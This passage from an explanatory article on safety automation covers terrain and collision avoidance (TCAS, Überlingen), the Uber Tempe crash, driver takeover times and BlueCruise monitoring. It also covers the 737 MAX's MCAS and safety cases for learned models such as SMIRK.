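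LeClair and colleagues borrow a measure from TCAS called the risk ratio, which is the risk of collision with the system divided by the risk without it. A ratio below 1 means the system makes flying safer overall. The risk with the system has three parts: collisions it was never meant to prevent, collisions it tries and fails to prevent, and collisions it causes. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX as evidence that regulators have to count collisions the system causes too.

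As an invented example, suppose a fleet without the system would have 10 collisions with terrain in ten million flight hours. With the system, one still happens because the system wasn't designed to prevent it, and another because the recovery fails. LeClair and colleagues propose that, in cruise, mistaken activations serious enough to create a risk of collision should happen no more than once per 100,000 hours. At that limit, the fleet would have 100 such activations. If pilots stop 98 in time and the other two end in crashes, the ratio of crashes with the system to crashes without it is (1 + 1 + 2)/10, or 0.4. If pilots stop only 90 and the other ten end in crashes, the ratio rises to 1.2, and the fleet would be safer without the system.

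In 2019, American general aviation had 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours from all causes. The proposed limit would allow dangerous activations at almost the same rate in cruise, and at ten times that rate near airports. It is therefore acceptable only if nearly all these mistakes end harmlessly.

LeClair and colleagues require a manual disconnect and a clear alert to the pilot, and they say the autopilot should limit how sharply it can respond to a bad command. They expect pilots to handle a mistaken activation well on a clear day. In cloud, where pilots are more likely to need the system, they expect pilots to handle one less well, because pilots have to check other instruments before they know whether the system is wrong.

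They treat failing to prevent a collision more leniently than causing one. They propose testing whether the system would clear the terrain more often than an average pilot would from the same position. For a disoriented civil pilot, they accept activation with 4 to 10 seconds to spare. This is much earlier than on the F-16, and many pilots could still recover on their own in that time.

Tests of one civil version show how hard it is to avoid unnecessary activations. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system protected the aircraft in 98.5% of more than 60,000 simulated dangerous situations. But on over 30% of more than 8,000 real flights, it would have activated unnecessarily at least once, often near an airport. That is at least 2,400 unnecessary activations in roughly 3,000 hours,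 or about 0.8 per hour. LeClair and colleagues' goal is one per 1,000 hours in cruise, and they would tolerate only one every 10 hours even for continuous low flying in mountains. Pilots would very likely switch off the version tested, which Hook and colleagues conclude needs more tuning.

### The Überlingen collision

Two aircraft avoiding each other can both turn or descend into the same place, a risk that doesn't arise when an aircraft is avoiding the ground. TCAS prevents this by exchanging radio messages between the two aircraft so that their pilots receive opposite instructions. According to LeClair and colleagues, the instruction usually comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest, and the design assumes that pilots respond within about 5 seconds.

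On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev and a DHL Boeing 757 were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual alert that would have warned the controller of the conflict. The times below follow the 2004 report by Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU.

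| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerted both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller told the Tupolev crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeated the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS instructed the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing crew told the controller about their TCAS descent |
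| 8 | TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collided at about 34,900 feet |

The Boeing crew followed TCAS. On the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out the TCAS command to climb, but the crew kept descending as the controller had instructed. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

The controller's instruction would probably have worked if the Boeing had stayed level. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, enough to pass safely underneath. The TCAS instructions would probably have worked too if both crews had followed them. The collision happened because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

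The controller did not know about the TCAS instructions, which did not appear on the radar screen, and the Tupolev crew did not know what instruction TCAS had given the Boeing crew. The rules were unclear about which instruction should prevail, and the Tupolev's manual treated TCAS as a backup to air traffic control. TCAS's designers had described it the same way, and *Air Safety* (1988), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, calls it an independent airborne backup to the ground-based system. But a backup is useful only if people act on it when the main system fails, and a late instruction from the controller can be part of that failure.

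In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction immediately, even if it conflicts with the controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to it. Once they report that they are responding to TCAS, the controller must not try to change their flight path until they are clear of the conflict.

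Engineers also changed the software. At Überlingen, TCAS kept instructing the Boeing to descend although the Tupolev was descending too. A later version, 7.1, is better at detecting when one crew is not complying and can reverse the other crew's instruction. ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, chooses its instructions differently but still has to coordinate them between aircraft.

### Do pilots follow the instructions?

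Pilots do not always obey a rule, even when it is clear. A 2007 study by James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT Lincoln Laboratory used radar recordings to examine how pilots around Boston responded to TCAS commands. Only 13% of the responses were as quick and strong as TCAS's designers had assumed. Another 63% were in the right direction but too slow or too weak, and 24% were in the opposite direction.

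If each of two crews had an independent 24% chance of moving the wrong way, exactly one of them would do so in 36% of encounters (2 × 0.24 × 0.76), and both aircraft would then climb or both would descend. The true figure is probably much lower, because many encounters involve a small aircraft without TCAS, and some of the Boston pilots may have gone the other way because they could see the traffic. The data show that pilots often responded less well than the designers expected, but they are old and cover only one area, so they are not a good estimate of compliance today.

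Slow responses matter because the climb is gentle. TCAS typically commands a climb of 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. With 20 seconds' warning, a pilot who responds after 5 seconds gains about 375 feet before the aircraft pass, ignoring the time needed to build up the climb. A pilot who responds after 10 seconds gains about 250 feet. An autopilot that responds after one second would gain about 475 feet and would not mistakenly descend instead.

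Airbus has offered an autopilot that can fly TCAS instructions since 2009, beginning with the A380. LeClair and colleagues note that standards for connecting TCAS to the autopilot have existed for more than a decade, and cite them as a precedent for automatic terrain avoidance in civil aircraft. Pilots can still disconnect the autopilot, but they no longer have to act for the aircraft to follow the instruction.

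The strongest objection to letting the autopilot fly TCAS instructions is that it would also fly mistaken ones. FAA guidance cited by LeClair and colleagues allows faults to cause one false instruction per 100,000 flight hours in cruise and one per 10,000 near airports. A false instruction usually causes an unnecessary climb or descent of a few hundred feet, which is much less dangerous than a missed instruction. But it can bring the plane closer to a third aircraft, and pilots who fly the instruction by hand may overreact and increase that risk. On balance, automatic flying is probably safer where the crew can watch it and intervene.

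### When the pilot knows better

Having little time to act does not alone justify putting the machine first. AEB and TCAS both have little time, and AEB often has less, yet drivers can usually interrupt it. How likely people are to be right when they disagree with the machine also matters.

With Auto GCAS, that is unlikely because the system acts so late. Pilots who know where the ground is will nearly always have pulled up already, so most of those still diving are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. The late activation also keeps unnecessary pull-ups rare. Airman Magazine reports that the test aircraft completed 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. The civil version that Hook and colleagues tested, however, would act while many pilots were still in control, and a pilot who objected near an airport would probably be right.

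The case for TCAS is different because airline crews are normally alert and have time to act, and unnecessary instructions are fairly common. TCAS does not take into account, for example, that a climbing aircraft's autopilot is about to level off 1,000 feet below another aircraft. The pilots know this and may correctly conclude that there is no danger. They should still follow the instruction, because the other crew may already be manoeuvring on the assumption that they will. A small deviation does little harm even if it is unnecessary, and it protects both aircraft if the pilots have misjudged the danger.

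Pilots who can see the other aircraft have a better reason to trust their own judgement, and doing so sometimes saves lives. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided after one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS, as happened at Überlingen the next year. One captain saw the other jet and dived at the last second, preventing a collision, though about 100 people were injured. But the conflict arose because that captain had not followed TCAS. Pilots can also identify the wrong aircraft, especially at night. At Überlingen, the controller told the Tupolev crew that the traffic was ahead to their right when it was to their left.

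The person's knowledge is most useful when it concerns their own aircraft. An F-16 pilot may know that the terrain map is wrong, and needs the paddle switch for that case. An airline crew may know that climbing would stall a damaged aircraft, and the international rule lets them refuse to climb. The crew is much less able to predict what the other aircraft will do, because its next move may depend on a TCAS instruction they cannot hear.

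## Can a person catch the machine's mistakes in time?

A driver who interrupts emergency braking is reacting to something the car has just done. A machine's failure to act is harder to catch, because nothing happens to attract the person's attention.

On 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software made a mistake. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the car never braked hard, and the operator began to steer only 0.02 seconds before the impact.

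### How the Uber car missed a pedestrian

The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States and can recommend changes but not order them. In that collision, the car was travelling at about 70 km/h on a dry, lit road at about 10 pm.

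| Seconds before impact | How the software labelled Herzberg | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately none and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
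| 1.5 | Unknown object | None, but partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for its class. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane, and it treated unknown objects as stationary. Whenever the software relabeled an object, it discarded the object's past positions, including those that showed Herzberg was walking across the road.

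The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but only if it kept labelling the object as a pedestrian for long enough to measure its speed. It never gave Herzberg that label. A simpler program that ignored the labels and extended a line through her past positions might well have predicted the collision sooner.

With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to steer around the object. With 1.2 seconds left, that was no longer possible, and avoiding a collision would have taken braking harder than 7 m/s², the most Uber allowed. The software then held back any braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to limit false activations. During that second, the software could check whether the hazard was real and look for another path, or the operator could take over. But the car didn't alert the operator when the delay began.

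After the delay, the car still could not stop in time. Uber had designed it to brake hard only if that would prevent a collision, not just make one less severe. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown.

Without the delay, the car would still have hit Herzberg at more than 50 km/h, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and needed about 27 metres to stop at 7 m/s². Braking that hard at once would have cut the impact speed from 63 km/h to about 28 km/h, but at the permitted rate the brakes would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach full force.

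The car was a Volvo XC90 with its own AEB, which turned off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its AEB on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The AEB would have braked 1.4 seconds before the impact. It prevented the collision in 17 variations, because the slower car gave Herzberg time to walk clear, and reduced the impact speed to less than 16 km/h in the other three.

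The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got similar results on a track. Volvo's AEB would have recognised the emergency only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's software did, so braking hard straight away accounted for much of the difference.

After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency so that both systems could run together. It also removed the delay and kept an object's history when its label changed. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact.

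The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down towards it for about a third of the time the vehicle was moving. The last glance began 6 seconds before impact and lasted 5 seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. That should be enough for someone already driving, but it leaves little margin for someone only supervising. Earlier in the trip, the operator took 3 seconds to take control after an audible alert that the software was disengaging.

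The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's poor supervision. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one about five months earlier. Supervisors rarely reviewed the cabin camera recordings, although those recordings had shown 18 operators breaking the company's phone rules in less than a year.

### How long it takes to take over

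Researchers usually measure takeover time from an alert or the appearance of a hazard until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions, and the mean of these was 2.72 seconds.

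The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which drivers had no reason to hurry. In the most urgent conditions, typically with a collision no more than 8 seconds away, the mean was 2.25 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which removes many other differences between experiments.

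| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the driver has to act | 1.35 s longer |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s longer |
| Eyes closed before the takeover | 1.19 s longer |
| Other traffic on the road | 0.49 s longer |
| Reading or watching something without holding it | 0.29 s longer |
| An alert, compared with no alert | 0.58 s shorter |
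| A driver's second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 s shorter |
| An audible alert, compared with a visual one alone | 1.41 s shorter |

The results for closed eyes, traffic and audible alerts each come from five studies or fewer, so they are less certain. Another analysis, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, covers 51 studies and links alerts to a much larger reduction of 64.7%. How much an alert helps probably depends on how obvious the hazard is without one.

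These experiments mostly test a favourable case in which the car detects that it needs help and alerts the driver. Only 34 of the 520 averages come from conditions with no alert. In Tempe, the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, so the operator would have had to notice the mistake unaided.

An average also hides the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, make this point about the meta-analysis and add that it measured how quickly people took over, not how well. A driver who grabbed the wheel after one second and swerved into the next lane would count as having responded quickly.

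Even the average response is too slow for emergency braking, where the system typically has one to two seconds. At 100 km/h, AEB must start 1.74 seconds before impact. A driver who takes 2.25 seconds to respond and then brakes equally hard needs the alert about 4 seconds before impact, when the obstacle is 111 metres away. If the alert comes only when AEB should have started, the car will hit the obstacle before the driver brakes.

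A false activation can be over just as quickly. In 2.25 seconds of full braking, a car travelling at 50 km/h would already have stopped, and one travelling at 100 km/h would have slowed to 35 km/h. The studies covered only people with their hands and feet off the controls, so a driver who is already steering and using the pedals should respond faster. That driver may be able to cut false braking short, but probably can't prevent it.

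### Why attention fades

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, described the underlying problem in the 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate a task because they think a machine will do it better than a person, then ask the person to check that the machine is doing it properly. Bainbridge cited vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people's attention slips after about half an hour of watching for rare events.

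Skills also fade without practice. Someone who rarely flies or drives by hand still has to take over when conditions are unusual and the task is harder than normal. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, which need human intervention least often, may require the most investment in training.

The NTSB cites later research that found the same loss of attention among air traffic controllers, pilots and people monitoring simulated industrial equipment. People were worse at noticing failures when they were rare. The Tempe operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving.

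Drivers' trust in a system can cancel out improvements in its software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system makes 100 dangerous mistakes per million kilometres and an alert driver misses 5% of them, leaving five uncorrected. An improved version makes only ten mistakes, but drivers have learned to trust it and miss 60% of them. Six mistakes now go uncorrected, so driving is slightly more dangerous than before. If drivers missed only 30%, three would go uncorrected and driving would be safer.

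Laboratory experiments probably underestimate the problem, because researchers need the system to fail while the participant is in the simulator. A driver who faces several failures in an hour has good reason to stay alert, and the second takeover is one second faster than the first. But a car owner may drive for years before the system misses a stationary vehicle.

Studies on real roads avoid this weakness. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) cites 2025 research by Reagan and colleagues that compared older and newer driver assistance systems from the same carmaker. The newer systems steered for longer without interruption, and their drivers spent considerably more time on other activities.

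Drivers often use these systems on easy roads, where their attention might wander anyway, so comparisons with manual driving can exaggerate the systems' effect on attention. But in an IIHS survey cited by the NTSB, owners of three makes of car said they were more likely to do other things while driving with the system on, and thought it was safer to do so than when driving manually.

### Hands-free driving and the cameras that watch the driver

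Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that steers, accelerates and brakes on mapped highways. Drivers can take their hands off the wheel but must still watch the road. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at about 120 km/h, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked, and the crashes killed three people.

Both crashes involved a limitation that Ford knew about. Ford designed BlueCruise's adaptive cruise control not to slow at high speed for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. A distant sign or bridge can look like a stopped car, and braking for it could surprise drivers behind. The NTSB puts the threshold at 65 mph (105 km/h), while NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) puts it at 62 mph (100 km/h).

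AEB, a separate system, was switched on in both cars but did not detect either hazard with enough confidence to brake. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current camera-and-radar AEB to do so at that speed in the dark. As with Uber's one-second delay, a measure to prevent false activations left the driver to deal with the hazard.

BlueCruise uses a camera on the steering column to monitor the driver's gaze, and it triggers an alert if the driver looks away from the road for 5 seconds without a break. In the version the NTSB examined, a 0.2-second glance ahead restarted the timer. A driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.9 seconds and then ahead for 0.2 could therefore spend 96% of the time looking away without ever triggering an alert.

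The San Antonio driver's behaviour was less extreme but had the same result. In the last 5 seconds before the crash, the driver looked at the central screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, glancing at the road for 0.4 seconds or less between looks. The monitoring system classified the driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence. Over the last 30 seconds, the driver looked away for 14 to 20 seconds in total and received two alerts, the second one 8 seconds before the crash.

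Euro NCAP, which rates car safety in Europe, has a stricter standard for its top ratings. The system must alert drivers who look away for 3 seconds at a time, or for a total of 10 seconds within any 30. The count resets only when the driver looks ahead for 2 seconds. The San Antonio driver would have exceeded the 10-second limit, so a system that met this standard should have given an alert that BlueCruise did not give.

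A stricter timer would not have solved one problem in the Philadelphia crash. The system recorded that the driver was looking through the windscreen, when the driver was probably looking at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. The driver had also been drinking and was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone.

NTSB investigators tested this by putting another person in the same position in a similar car. Whenever that person looked at a phone held there, the system recorded them as looking at the road ahead. The camera measures where a driver's eyes point, which is weak evidence of what the driver sees and even weaker evidence of what the driver is thinking about.

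In March 2026, the NTSB recommended that Ford's monitoring system detect repeated short distractions and distinguish a phone from the road behind it. It also asked Ford to no longer let drivers use BlueCruise with AEB switched off. According to a CNN report published by KVIA, Ford said it would seriously consider the recommendations and noted that the NTSB had found no equipment failures in BlueCruise.

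NHTSA has been investigating Ford's BlueCruise since April 2024. In January 2025, it upgraded the investigation, which covers about 129,000 cars, and said it would evaluate whether drivers can respond when the system reaches its limits. It asked Ford for more data in *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025).

*Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*, by Dnistran, reports the company's announcement of that total in December 2026. At the average American death rate, a billion miles of driving would involve about a dozen deaths, compared with the three in these crashes. The difference is weak evidence that the system is safer, because highways are safer than most roads and the NTSB found that crash reporting for such systems is probably incomplete. The death count also reflects the car and driver together, so it doesn't show how many of the system's mistakes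 drivers corrected.

American law does not require driver monitoring for Level 2 systems, though the NTSB has asked for it since 2020. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026, whether or not an assistance system is on. These warnings should help with drivers who look away for too long, but they do less for a driver who is looking at the road and thinking about something else.

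### The Boeing 737 MAX

MCAS, the software involved in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, did not use machine learning. Boeing added it because the aircraft's larger engines tended to push the nose up in certain steep manoeuvres. If a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

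Pilots could interrupt MCAS with a switch on the control wheel that moved the tail back, but if the sensor reading was still high, MCAS started again 5 seconds after they released the switch. To stop it for good, they had to flip two cutout switches between the seats, which disconnected the electric motor that moved the tail, and then adjust the tail by turning a wheel by hand.

On earlier 737s, pilots could also pull back on the control column to stop the tail's motor from pushing the nose down. Boeing disabled this feature for MCAS because the software was meant to work while the pilot was pulling back. As a result, this natural response to a dropping nose no longer stopped the motor.

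On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. According to the final report by Indonesia's accident investigators, the captain's control column shook almost from takeoff, falsely warning of a stall, and the crew received alerts about unreliable speed and altitude readings. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down.

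The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections. Neither used the cutout switches, and all 189 people on board died. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the crew had no description of it.

After the crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots to use the cutout switches, but a second 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed on 10 March 2019. A sensor failed shortly after takeoff, and the crew flipped the switches about 40 seconds after MCAS first activated. By then the nose was already hard to hold up, and the engines were still at takeoff power. As the aircraft accelerated, the force of the air on the tail made the manual wheel too hard to turn. The crew appear to have reconnected the motor for help, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

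The NTSB examined Boeing's safety assessment in its September 2019 recommendations. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS activation and counter it promptly, which allowed it to rate the fault as less than catastrophic. In simulator tests, Boeing moved the tail but did not simulate the failed sensor, so the pilots experienced the nose-down movement without the shaking column and other alerts.

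The response time mattered because MCAS kept moving the tail until somebody acted, at about 0.27 degrees per second and up to 2.5 degrees for each activation. According to a 2020 report by a committee of the US House of Representatives, federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within 4 seconds, by which time the tail would have moved 1.1 degrees. The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, which is long enough for the tail to move the full 2.5 degrees.

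The crews' actions also contributed. When Ethiopia published its final report in 2022, the NTSB agreed that MCAS had pushed the nose down but objected that the report neglected the crew's performance. It argued that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures in place at the time, which included controlling the aircraft's speed. Even if that is true, a safety assessment has to estimate how often ordinary crews will carry out the procedure correctly under those conditions.

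In 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA to address this problem. They included developing better ways to test estimates of how pilots will respond to a fault, and requiring manufacturers to consider every alert the fault would trigger when making those estimates. The NTSB also wanted cockpit systems to help pilots identify the most important problem when many alerts sound at once.

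Boeing also changed MCAS so that less depends on the pilots. Since the 737 MAX returned to service in late 2020, MCAS has compared readings from both sensors and does not activate if they disagree substantially. It can activate only once per event, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the column.

### When people do catch mistakes

People catch many of these mistakes. The evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. The crew, who had a third pilot in the cockpit, noticed that the tail moved by itself whenever they stopped correcting it. They used the cutout switches to turn off the motor that moved the tail, turned it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. They then flew to Jakarta, adjusting the tail by hand.

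That crew had an extra person to think about the problem and enough altitude to try different responses. They did not fully report what had happened, so the next crew did not have the explanation the earlier crew had worked out.

Drivers also correct the machine's mistakes. NHTSA collected 2,004 reports about Ford's driver assistance that did not involve a crash, compared with 32 crashes. Many of the non-crash reports described cruise control that failed to slow for a stopped or slow vehicle, so the driver had to brake hard or the AEB intervened. We can't calculate a success rate from these figures, because most drivers who brake in time never report it and the reports also cover other complaints. But the reports do show that supervision can prevent crashes when the driver is looking at the road.

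The amount of warning makes the biggest difference. Earlier reviews summarised by Zhang and colleagues suggest that less than 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, while about 10 seconds is usually enough. A car can give that much warning when it is approaching the end of its mapped route, but not when a child runs out from behind a parked car or when its software has labelled a hazard as harmless.

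A clear signal helps because the person doesn't have to work out that something is wrong before deciding what to do. But it doesn't guarantee a good response. Most of the pilots' recorded responses to TCAS instructions around Boston fell short of what the system's designers had assumed.

Practice should help with the rest. Airline pilots rehearse engine failures in a simulator until the response is familiar, and they could do the same for a faulty sensor that triggers several alerts at once. Car owners rarely get such training. The one-second improvement between a driver's first and second takeovers suggests that even one rehearsal would help, although the experiments don't show how long the benefit lasts. A driver who practises on the day of purchase may have forgotten how to respond by the time the car makes a serious mistake.

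Another approach is to give the driver more to do. In some Level 2 systems, the driver and the software steer together. According to research by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura, which the NTSB cites, shared steering centres the car less precisely in its lane but keeps the driver more engaged. Carmakers may find it hard to sell, since many customers pay for hands-free driving so they can do less.

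## What must be shown before a model is given control of the brakes?

Drivers often notice a machine's mistakes too late to correct them, so a carmaker has to show before a car goes on sale that dangerous mistakes will be rare. Carmakers usually do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough to use. One bad assumption can undermine the whole case, as when Boeing assumed that pilots would respond promptly if MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, activated by mistake.

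### A small safety case

A safety case has claims, evidence, arguments for why the evidence supports the claims, and stated assumptions. Suppose a carmaker claims that its pedestrian braking system is acceptably safe on dry city streets in daylight, at up to 60 km/h. A much simplified case might look like this.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Argument | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car brakes in time for pedestrians | Track tests with adult and child dummies | The dummies look like people to the camera and radar | The tyres and brakes are in good condition |
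| It rarely brakes for nothing | 300,000 km of driving without a false activation | The routes resemble those that customers drive | The test drivers reported every false activation |
| Drivers can interrupt mistaken braking | Trials with ordinary drivers | The drivers were not expecting the car to brake | Owners know that pressing the accelerator works |
| The system turns itself off in rain and darkness | Tests in rain and at dusk | The tests include gradual changes as well as sudden ones | The camera's view is not blocked |

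The arguments linking test results to how a car will behave on the road are easy to overlook. If a child dummy reflects radar more strongly than a real child does, the test results are still correct, but they are much weaker evidence that the car will stop for children.

"Acceptably safe" also needs a definition. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) suggest basing it on the performance of an existing system, on published standards, or on the views of experts and users. These can lead to different definitions. For example, a system might be safer than the one it replaces but still brake without cause more often than its owners will tolerate.

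### What a learned model adds

Engineers can specify what a brake controller should do at each pedal position and check the code against that specification, but nobody can describe as completely what a pedestrian looks like. Carmakers therefore use learned models to detect pedestrians, and the models are hard to check for the same reason. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) treats the training data as a replacement for the detailed specification.

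Engineers still have to turn their intentions into something they can measure. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of turning "identify pedestrians at a crossing" into a rule about the boxes that the detector draws. Each box may be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would contain the whole pedestrian. A detector that never drew a box would satisfy this rule, so engineers need to add other requirements, and it is hard to know when the list is complete.

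The model also depends on which examples its developers collected and how they labelled them. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for predicting acute kidney failure for which 93.6% of the training data came from men. They also cite a model for reading eye scans whose developers first settled disagreements between three specialists by majority vote. When the developers had the same three specialists agree on a label instead, the model made 30% fewer errors, although the model itself had not changed.

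Finally, a learned model can fail even when no part is broken. Engineers can measure how fast brake hoses wear out, but a network that is no longer being trained always gives the same answer to the same image. If that answer is wrong, it is wrong in every car that runs the network, and replacing the hardware will not correct it.

It is still possible to give such a network a failure probability, as Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. The probability comes from how often the network meets an image that it gets wrong:

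failure probability = sum of the probabilities of all the images that the network gets wrong.

The figure therefore depends on where people drive. A network that misses pedestrians under umbrellas would fail far more often in rainy Bergen than in Phoenix.

### The main standards

ISO 26262, the main automotive standard for functional safety, covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) notes that conventional standards like it do not address the particular characteristics of machine learning.

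ISO 21448 covers hazards that remain when everything works as designed but the design is inadequate, including hazards from foreseeable misuse. The Uber software that discarded Elaine Herzberg's past positions is a good example of inadequate design, because nothing in the car had broken. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles, including how to manage training data and build the safety argument.

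UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers vehicles that operate without human supervision. It sets out what their safety case should address and requires an independent assessment, but sets no pass mark for performance. AEB in a car with a driver is outside its main scope.

### SMIRK, a worked example

These standards leave manufacturers to decide how much evidence is enough, and manufacturers rarely publish their safety cases. The most detailed public example is for SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system that exists only in a simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published the system's code and data and a complete safety case for its learned component.

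They used AMLAS, a method that Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York. It has six stages: defining the scope, setting requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. The stages produce 34 items, including documents, data sets and test logs. Engineers are expected to return to earlier stages when they find problems.

In SMIRK, a simulated radar detects an object that the car would hit in less than 4 seconds. A neural network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the image is too different from the training data to trust, and a few hand-written rules reject impossible results, such as flying pedestrians. If the object passes these checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

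SMIRK's operating conditions are very narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight, with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

Borg and colleagues identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking unnecessarily. They rated missing a pedestrian as more severe but easy for the driver to control, since the driver can also brake, and unnecessary braking as less severe but almost impossible to control. Rating a missed pedestrian as easy to control is generous, because automatic emergency braking matters most when the driver has not seen the pedestrian.

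They then set numerical targets for the detector, some taken from earlier work on pedestrian crossings. It must process at least ten images a second and locate each pedestrian to within 50 cm. The table below lists four other requirements, with the results on images not used in training.

| Requirement | Detector alone | With the check for unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections in at least 93% of images, within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
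| Misses in at most 7% of images, within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1 false detections per 100 images, within 80 m | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| At most 1% of five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% |

**Data.** AMLAS requires the data to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For SMIRK, this meant every image had to show the road from the car's point of view, and the set had to include pedestrians at all angles, at distances from 10 to 100 metres, and partly hidden. Borg and colleagues generated 4,928 scenes with eight simulated people and 100 scenes with simple shapes, such as cones and cubes. They based the mix of men, women and children on pedestrian deaths in Sweden, but included more women to reduce a possible bias.

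The developers trained the detector on three of the eight people and kept three others for the final verification: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Testing on different people matters because a detector can do well on the people it was trained on without being able to recognise anyone else. Engineers from a different company, who had not helped to develop the model, did the verification.

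The detector alone failed the requirement for false detections, so the result depends on the check for unfamiliar images. This check uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a much smaller set of numbers and tries to reconstruct the image from them. It learned to do this on the training images, so it should reconstruct similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the reconstruction error is above a threshold, SMIRK rejects the object in that image and every later one.

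The check rejected all the simple shapes. Most of the remaining false detections were distant children whose boxes the detector had drawn inaccurately, and braking for them would have been right. But the check also rejected real pedestrians, which raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927.

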